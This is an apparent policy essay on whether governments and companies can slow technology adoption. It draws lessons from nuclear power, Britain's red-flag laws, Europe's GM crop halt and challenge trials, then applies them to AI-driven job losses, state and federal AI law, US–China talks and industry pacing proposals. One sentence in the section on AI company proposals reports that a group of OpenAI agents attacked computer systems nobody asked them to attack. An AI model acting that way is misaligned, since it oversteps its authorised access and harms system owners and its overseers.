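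In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Regulators issued no operating licences for ten months and then required evacuation plans for every new plant. Plants finished in the 1960s had taken 40 to 60 months to build, but those of the late 1970s routinely took 150 to 200, according to *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke 2026). Construction costs rose from about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to nearly $11,000 for the most expensive plants, in 2010 dollars.

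The two reactors begun at Vogtle in Georgia in 2013 were the first since 1978 that an American utility started and went on to finish. Together they cost about $35 billion. Even after new orders stopped, American nuclear generation more than doubled from 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, to 1990, as plants already under construction opened.

### Regulation, demand and interest rates

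Reactor orders fell from 28 in 1974 to 4 in 1975, before the accident, so the accident can't explain the drop. Utilities had also cancelled 52 reactors by the end of 1978. An oil embargo in 1973 had raised the price of electricity and slowed the economy. Before the embargo, utilities expected peak demand to grow by about 7% a year or more. By 1982 their forecasts ranged from 1.8% to 4.2%, depending on the region. A utility with 10,000 megawatts of capacity has to add about 9,700 in ten years if demand grows by 7% a year, but only about 3,400 if it grows by 3%.

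The Energy Information Administration collected the reasons for the 100 reactor cancellations, often several for each. Utilities cited lower demand for 52 reactors, trouble raising money for 44, regulation for 38, and cheaper alternatives, particularly coal, for 18. They never gave regulation as the only reason. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) also listed falling demand growth first, then finance, then slow and uncoordinated regulation.

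Weak demand should have hurt coal and gas plants too, but utilities cancelled only 39 of those, with about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors. Reactors were more vulnerable because they cost more and took longer to build, and regulation contributed to both.

Regulation also made high interest rates more damaging. Suppose a plant would cost $1 billion if a utility could build it overnight. The table shows the final cost if the utility borrows the money evenly over the construction period and interest compounds continuously.

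| Construction time | 6% interest | 12% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $1.17 billion | $1.37 billion |
| 12 years | $1.46 billion | $2.24 billion |

From a baseline of five years' construction and 6% interest, doubling the interest rate alone adds $0.20 billion, and the longer construction time alone adds $0.30 billion. Both changes together add $1.07 billion, more than twice the sum of their separate effects, so the total cannot be divided neatly between regulators and lenders.

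Overnight cost excludes interest, so comparing it makes the effect of regulation easier to see. Reactors under construction at the time of Three Mile Island had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Pielke blames rule changes during construction. That is probably partly right, but slow projects were also more likely to be unfinished when the accident happened, which exaggerates the difference. One of the unfinished plants, St. Lucie 2 in Florida, took only six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, according to Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

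*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) traced 72% of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. New rules created much of this work, but poor management added to it. In one survey, workers lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools.

The paper estimated the direct effect of safety regulation only for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Interruptions to construction by safety staff accounted for about 30% of the increase in that building's cost between 1976 and 2017. IFP applies the 30% to whole plants, which the estimate doesn't support because the building makes up only 3–4% of a plant's cost. The 30% figure also leaves out the cost of designing plants to meet new safety rules, so the full effect of regulation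 was probably larger.

Demand and finance therefore explain most of the collapse in orders. Regulation had more effect on the remaining plants, which it made slower and more expensive to build. Those delays and costs then discouraged new orders. At the end of the 1980s, GAO found that high costs and strong public opposition were still deterring utilities.

### Why France built faster

France suffered the same oil shock and responded by building more reactors. The government announced its programme, the Messmer Plan, without a public or parliamentary debate. The state-owned utility built reactors in series that shared a design. Each reactor typically took 65 to 90 months to build, and costs rose only modestly within each series. France now gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, compared with about 20% in the United States.

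France's nuclear programme shows that a rich country could keep building reactors through the 1970s and 1980s, but comparing it with the United States doesn't isolate the effect of regulation. France also had a single buyer, a standard design and state-backed loans, while dozens of American utilities bought different designs from four competing suppliers. The French state could also keep building when demand fell short of its forecasts, and by the late 1980s France had more capacity than it needed.

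South Korea reported even better results, with costs falling by about 40% between its first reactor and its most recent. But no independent auditor has checked these figures. Researchers at the Breakthrough Institute compiled much of the international data, and Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, accused them of choosing figures selectively and hiding the real cost of construction.

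### Deaths from the fossil fuels burned instead

Utilities that didn't build reactors mostly burned coal and gas, which pollute the air. AI Impacts estimated the deaths that the United States could avoid if nuclear power replaced a fifth of its electricity, or 800 terawatt-hours a year:

- Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, so replacing it would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year.
- Gas causes about 3, so replacing it would prevent about 2,000.
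- Nuclear power causes about 0.03, or roughly 20 deaths a year for the same amount of electricity.

The coal figure comes from older European research and probably overstates the harm from American plants with modern filters. But even a large correction would leave nuclear power much safer than coal.

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that reactor-building fell sharply after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, mainly in democracies, and that American politicians who received money from fossil fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power. Their estimate of the resulting loss is much larger, at 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States, but they caution against taking the worldwide figure literally.

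The American figure looks far too high. The calculation assumes that the United States would have built more than 170 additional reactors if earlier trends had continued, according to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*. But American utilities had not ordered a reactor for more than seven years before Chernobyl.

The best evidence comes from Germany, which closed working reactors. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that closing about half of them after Japan's Fukushima accident in 2011 led to 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The closures also added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, compared with a gain of $0.2 billion from less waste and a lower risk of accidents.

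### Britain's Locomotive Acts

In 1865 Britain's Parliament limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Each vehicle needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Legislators were thinking of heavy steam engines, which frightened horses, damaged roads and occasionally exploded. In 1878 Parliament dropped the flag but still required someone to walk 20 yards ahead.

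The law covered almost any vehicle not pulled by an animal, so it also applied to petrol cars when they appeared. Karl Benz patented his car in Germany in 1886, and French companies were selling cars by the early 1890s. Parliament exempted light vehicles in 1896 and allowed them up to 14 miles an hour, a limit that officials reduced to 12.

Although the restrictions lasted 31 years, they probably delayed British motoring by ten years at most, because there were few practical cars before 1886. Steam engines still spread on British farms, where speed mattered little. France took the early lead in cars and made about half of the world's output in 1903. The red flag law may have prevented Britain from leading the industry, but Britain narrowed the gap with France fairly quickly. By 1913 it made about 34,000 vehicles a year, compared with 45,000 in France, though by then the United States was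 far ahead of both.

### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

After October 1998, the EU approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops until May 2004, when it allowed imports of a type of sweet maize. Scientists make GM crops by changing their DNA directly, often so that they resist insects or weedkiller, and European law required official approval before companies could sell them. No law required the halt, but in June 1999 five countries, including France and Italy, said they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing.

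GM crops had caused no serious accident, but Europeans had recently learned that "mad cow disease" could pass from beef to people, after officials had told them beef was safe. Shoppers could also refuse GM food without giving up much, since it tasted no better and was not noticeably cheaper.

Farmers elsewhere kept adopting GM crops, and the area planted worldwide grew from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled in favour of the United States, Canada and Argentina, which had complained that the EU's delays broke trade rules.

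Formally, the halt lasted five and a half years, but its effect on European farming has lasted much longer. European farmers still grow only one GM crop on any scale, a maize that the EU approved in 1998. The German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina in 2012. But European livestock eat large amounts of imported GM soya, so Europe restricted growing GM crops far more than using them.

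### The AI Impacts case studies

AI Impacts published its nuclear study alongside two others with the same title, one on geoengineering and one on vaccine challenge trials. The geoengineering study covers proposals to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In a challenge trial, researchers infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* found cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching earlier writing. It looked for technologies that someone had a strong reason to pursue but held back from because they might harm others. The cases can therefore show how societies restrain a technology, but not how often they succeed. The value estimates below come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

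| Technology | Who held it back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Regulators, politicians and voters | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Geoengineering | Climate scientists and environmental groups | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Covid-19 challenge trials | Ethics boards and drug regulators | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in total |

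Very small groups had surprising influence over geoengineering. Scientists published only one or two papers a year on it until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo against studying it. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Between 2010 and 2023, researchers twice tried to arrange outdoor experiments, and environmental groups helped stop both. But in 2025, a British government agency agreed to fund several small ones.

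Medical ethics boards are cautious for a different reason. A board may become notorious for approving a trial that goes wrong, but it gets little credit for approving one that saves lives. The first Covid-19 challenge trial started too late to help test the first vaccines.

AI Impacts estimated that earlier challenge trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months and saved 90,000 to 110,000 American lives. A second method, which compared death rates before and after vaccination began, gave only 20,000. Even two months looks optimistic, because the estimate assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, about six months after scientists published the virus's genome, but AI Impacts cites eight months as the fastest possible time. Factories also couldn't make enough doses at first, so earlier approval would not have brought every vaccination forward by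 two months.

The geoengineering total also overstates how tempted anyone was, because the trillions are benefits to the whole world. AI Impacts estimates the net gain to a single large country at about $10 billion a year. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) gives this uncertainty about who would have gained as the main reason for doubting that the cases show strong resistance. It also says that safety oversight made American reactors ten times as expensive to build, but the construction studies don't support this.

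The doubt matters for AI because an employer that replaces a clerk with AI keeps most of the savings. Geoengineering had few buyers with such an incentive, so the restraint it faced would probably do much less to slow office software.

### What made these technologies easier to slow

The cases differ in features that affect whether a government can slow a technology. The last two rows show how AI compares on those features.

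| Technology | Visible sites? | Cost to the user | Suppliers | Dramatic accident? | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Yes | Billions of dollars | Few | Yes | Coal and gas |
| Road vehicles before 1896 | Yes | Moderate | Many | Some boiler explosions | Horses and railways |
| GM crops | Partly, with seed tests | Low | Few | No, but a recent food scare | Ordinary seed |
| Geoengineering | Yes | Billions a year | None established | No | Cutting emissions |
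| Challenge trials | Yes | Moderate | Few | Past research abuses | Ordinary trials |
| AI data centres | Yes | Often billions of dollars | Few chip makers | Not yet | Older or foreign data centres |
| AI office software | No | Low | Few leading developers, but many copies | Not yet | People |

An accident helps opponents of a technology, but Europe stopped approving GM crops without one. Governments have also slowed technologies that weren't expensive for their users. In every case, though, people had a substitute they could use immediately, which made the downsides of refusing the technology less obvious. Coal could replace nuclear power, for example, and deaths from coal smoke get less attention than a meltdown because they are spread over many years and places.

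Officials could also tell who was using or selling the technology. In the nuclear, GM and vaccine cases, companies needed permission first, and regulators could delay it. With early cars, police could see whether someone was walking in front, as the law required.

### Data centres and ordinary software

Like nuclear plants, data centres are large, fixed and expensive, and they need a grid connection. They also rely on chips from a few companies. Both meet local opposition, as The Capitol Forum's *Nuclear Won't Save the AI Buildout* reports. Technology companies want new reactors to power data centres, but Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that public opposition could obstruct those plans if local people bear the risks and get few of the benefits.

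Unlike a reactor, which has to be reasonably close to its customers, a data centre can serve an office on another continent. A reactor's purpose is also obvious, but Korzekwa points out that a building full of computers training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators could hold AI back for decades without a global police state, as they did with nuclear power. AI depends on a few chip suppliers, and research rarely moves abroad intact when one country restricts it. But the essay argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing others from copying it. A government worried about job losses in the next few years would mostly have to restrict models that already exist, which are far easier to copy than nuclear reactors.

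Slowing the use of nuclear power also slowed its improvement, because engineers had fewer plants to learn from. That is less likely with office software. If one country restricted it, developers would keep improving it for customers elsewhere, so the restriction would cost that country's employers more each year.

Office software has a good substitute for now, because people can still do most of the work. If a government banned AI from deciding insurance claims tomorrow, clerks would carry on deciding them at a higher cost. If the ban came after several years of dismissals, insurers would first have to hire and train new clerks. It is therefore easier to restrict the use of AI for a task before employers have replaced the people who do it.

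A serious AI accident could also lead to quick restrictions, as a robotaxi accident did in California, but the new rules would probably be about safety, not jobs. Job losses happen at thousands of employers over several years, so voters may never suddenly demand that the government act on them.

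## Who has the power to slow adoption, and can anyone do it alone?

Voters who wanted slower AI adoption would have no obvious institution to ask. The institutions responsible for unemployment mostly have no power over the software employers install. The regulators that do have that power usually have a legal duty to protect patients, passengers or consumers, not jobs.

### Who controls what

In the United States, authority is divided roughly like this:

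| Body | Responsible for unemployment? | Power over AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Yes | Almost none |
| Department of Labor | Yes | Very little |
| Product and transport regulators | No | Strong, but only over what they license |
| Courts | No | Only in cases that someone brings |
| State governments | Partly | Broad, unless federal law overrides them |
| President | Voters often think so | Federal purchasing and export controls |
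| Congress | Yes | Very broad |
| Employers | No | They decide what to install |
| AI companies | No | They decide what to sell, and to whom |

Congress is the only national body with both responsibility for jobs and broad power over AI use, but none of the bills described so far to tax, license or ban AI has become law. Employers and AI companies make most decisions about adopting AI and have no duty to consider unemployment.

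Labour law delays mass layoffs a little. American employers with 100 or more workers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. In the European Union, a mass dismissal generally can't take effect until 30 days after the employer notifies the authorities. Even on Levy Yeyati's fast path, most of the automation takes more than four years, so a delay of a month or two makes little difference.

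The EU splits authority differently. The European Central Bank's main task is price stability, so it has less responsibility for jobs than the Fed. The EU passed its AI Act under single-market rules, which require the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. EU-wide taxes and dismissal rules need every government's agreement, so any of the 27 could block an automation tax. But member states can act on their own, and the AI Act explicitly lets them pass laws that give workers more protection when employers use AI.

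### Why support is easier to pass than restraint

Support for displaced workers has visible recipients and spreads its cost over many people. A $1 billion training programme would cost each of the roughly 170 million people in the American labour force about $6. A token tax that raised the same amount from five AI companies would cost each of them $200 million, giving all five a good reason to lobby against it.

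The benefits of slowing adoption are also harder to see than the benefits of supporting workers. A clerk who gets a training grant knows where the money came from, but one who keeps her job because a law delayed her employer's software may never know that the law saved it. Her employer notices the cost of the delay immediately. Policies that slow adoption have to come before most of the layoffs, when few voters have lost anything, whereas politicians can promise support once unemployment is in the news.

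Brookings notes that training has support from both parties and is the centrepiece of the Trump administration's policy for a job market affected by AI. Restrictions on automation are more controversial.

Unions would normally lobby for such restrictions. But a 2024 Brookings analysis of more than 1,000 occupations found that the more exposed a job was to AI, the less likely the worker was to belong to a union. Just under 6% of all private-sector workers are union members.

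The restraints states have passed fit this pattern. Most are in health care, education and creative work, where professional groups and unions are fairly strong and legislators can present a rule as protection for patients or students. Bills in New York, Maine, Texas, Connecticut and other states would extend similar protection to others, such as media workers and truck drivers.

Public opinion is less of an obstacle to slowing adoption than these politics suggest. Brookings averaged recent polls and found that about three-quarters of American adults fear AI will lead to job losses. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development. The Gallup question was about safety, though, and a person could want safer AI without wanting employers to adopt it more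 slowly.

The Pew Research Center asked more directly about jobs in 2017, and 58% of Americans wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could replace with machines, even if the machines were better and cheaper. About as many, 60%, supported a guaranteed income if machines took over much of human work. But the poll is old, and Pew didn't ask whether people would pay higher prices to have those limits.

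### A firm that waits while its rivals automate

Suppose claims handling costs an insurer 10 cents of every dollar it collects in premiums, and AI can do the work for 30% of what clerks cost. A rival that automates all of it can cut its prices by 7%. If the insurer keeps its clerks and has loyal customers, it might survive being undercut for a year or two, but probably not for a decade.

Anna Tavis, who teaches human capital management at New York University, calls this a prisoner's dilemma in Dunham's *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's* (2026). She argues that only the government can regulate every employer at once, and that "doing it alone is basically surrender". "Surrender" is too strong for firms whose customers rarely switch, or for those that automate slowly to avoid mistakes. But her argument explains why a company such as Anthropic would accept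 limits on displacing workers only if they applied to every firm.

Employers can't easily agree among themselves to automate less, because competition law generally forbids rivals from jointly restricting output or keeping costs up. Collective bargaining is an exception. American unions can lawfully negotiate with a group of employers at once, as the West Coast dockers did in 1960, so no employer in the group gains an advantage by automating faster than the others. A union could do what Tavis thinks only a government can, but the workers most exposed to AI would first have to join one.

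### A state whose neighbours have looser rules

Businesses can respond to a state's rules by moving across the border. In 1998 the economist Thomas Holmes compared places on either side of American state borders. He treated laws that weakened unions as a sign of generally pro-business policy, and found that manufacturing's share of employment was about a third higher on the side that had them. But in 2010 Arindrajit Dube, William Lester and Michael Reich made a similar comparison for restaurants and found that higher minimum wages raised pay without measurable job losses. Restaurants, unlike factories, mostly can't serve their customers from the next state.

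By this logic, a state could restrict AI in classrooms, hospitals and taxis without losing much business. Office work is closer to manufacturing, because a firm can process claims or write software almost anywhere. The jobs most exposed to AI are therefore often the easiest to move.

A state can prevent some of this by regulating what companies sell to its residents, wherever they do the work. California bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states produce nearly all the pork Californians eat. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in 2023. States also regulate most insurance, so California could require that a person decide every claim on a policy sold there. An insurer couldn't avoid the rule by moving its claims office to Nevada. The rule would slow automation, but it wouldn't necessarily keep the jobs in California, because the person deciding the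 claims could work in Nevada, or in Manila if the law allowed it.

This works best for big states. California has about 39 million people, too many for most insurers to give up, but an insurer that disliked a rule in Vermont could stop selling policies there. Since 1974, federal law has also prevented all states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover more than 60% of workers with insurance through their job.

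### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress can override state AI laws, but so far it has chosen not to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes other ways the Trump administration has tried to override state laws since December 2025.

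| Date | Federal action | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Executive order creating a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and denying some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | Puts pressure on states but can't repeal their laws |
| March 2026 | White House proposal for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | None unless Congress acts |
| July 2026 | Draft Federal Trade Commission statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules | None yet; courts would have to agree |

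The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the Commission can override state law. EPIC is right about the president, whose orders bind federal agencies but not state legislatures. The Commission's theory that it can override state law is weak but untested.

Lawsuits can help weaken a state's AI law even without a court ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced it with a milder one based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The lawsuits were probably only part of the reason, because Colorado had already postponed the original law before the executive order.

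Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have led the main effort in Congress. Their June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill they later introduced, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed letting any state law stand if it was more protective than the federal one.

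The bill explicitly preserves state rules on companies that deploy or use AI and on what states buy. A law requiring a person to decide insurance claims and New York's protections for public employees would both survive. If Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act, states would lose some control over how companies build AI but keep most of their power over how employers use it. The bill would have to be reintroduced in January, when Democrats take control of the House.

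### A country that restricts AI use alone

Italy has shown, on a small scale, that a single regulator in a medium-sized market can change the terms on which a company offers an AI product. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The service returned after the company added privacy notices and let people object to the use of their data for training.

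People quickly found ways around the block. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. A country would find it easier to restrict a hospital or an insurer, which has to keep records and can be fined, than an individual programmer.

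Leakage is a bigger problem for jobs than for pollution. In 2014 Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed models of what happens when some countries cut carbon emissions and others don't. In these models, emissions elsewhere rose by an average of 14% of the cut, so most of the benefit remained. There is no comparable estimate for limits on AI. But if a country stopped insurers from automating 1,000 clerks' jobs, and they sent 140 of those jobs to foreign contractors that use AI, 140 clerks would lose their jobs despite the rule, and the country would lose the business as well.

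A country that slowed AI across its whole economy would also fall behind its rivals. In the OECD's higher scenario, AI adds 0.9% a year to productivity. A country that gained only half of that would be about 4% poorer after ten years than if it had gained it all. Restricting a few local services would cost far less.

Governments of large markets have more choice. Companies often follow EU rules worldwide, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". Staffing rules are unlikely to spread this way, since an insurer can easily keep people handling claims in Paris and use software in Chicago. Companies may also withhold a product, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its new AI models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. That would have suited a government that wanted slower adoption, though people usually cite it as a reason to criticise the EU's rules.

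Governments can reduce leakage by acting together. In 2021, 136 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals. If one country taxes a company's profits below that rate, others can collect the difference, so a low-tax country gains little by staying out. A tax on automation could use a similar design. But the agreement took years to negotiate, and in January 2026 its members exempted American multinationals from the main rules after pressure from the US government.

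### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Slowing the development of AI requires more cooperation than slowing its use. New York can keep robotaxis off its streets whatever China does. But if American companies stopped improving their models, employers could switch to Chinese models as those caught up. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which makes this point about both companies and countries. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research.

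American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington, where he urged safeguards while Donald Trump resisted limits (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’*, 2026). China's official account said the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan's *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Both governments announced the most concrete result, a channel for dealing with AI-related incidents (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

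The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after the United States tightened its chip export controls. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety but gave few details, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

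These talks deal with accidents, misuse and weapons. Nothing either government has announced would limit how fast companies develop AI or how employers use it. Davenport reports in *Three Approaches to Slowing AI Down* that 80% of the experts the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed in 2026 thought regulation would stay fragmented, and 70% thought a major AI accident was the most likely trigger for change.

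### What AI companies propose

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay he published in September. He was worried mainly about losing control of AI, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps:

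- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thought some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

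The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI publicly supported Anthropic's Dario Amodei the same day. Within a week, four people who pay for chatbots sued all four companies, claiming that they had illegally agreed to slow down and so made subscriptions less valuable (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)). Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" from competition law for some safety discussions, but OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies could start without one.

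The companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement to slow down could also protect the leading companies from competitors. But without some exemption or a law that applies to all of them, each company has both legal and commercial reasons to keep going.

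Agreeing on what to limit is difficult too. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took his staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested voluntary limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. Developers would stop at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing OpenAI's results gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's results and said he was eager to work on shared measures.

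Even this measure needs adjusting before companies can compare their results, as Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Researchers usually average a model's prediction error over tokens, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models are equally good, with an average error of 1.2 per word. If one company uses 1.5 tokens per word and the other uses 2, their errors per token are 0.80 and 0.60. If the limit were 0.70, only the second company would have to stop. Measuring the error per word would fix this, and OpenAI staff said the adjustment was easy.

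Even if every developer in the world complied with such a limit, insurers could keep replacing clerks with existing models. A state could restrict that use without waiting for an agreement between the companies or with China.
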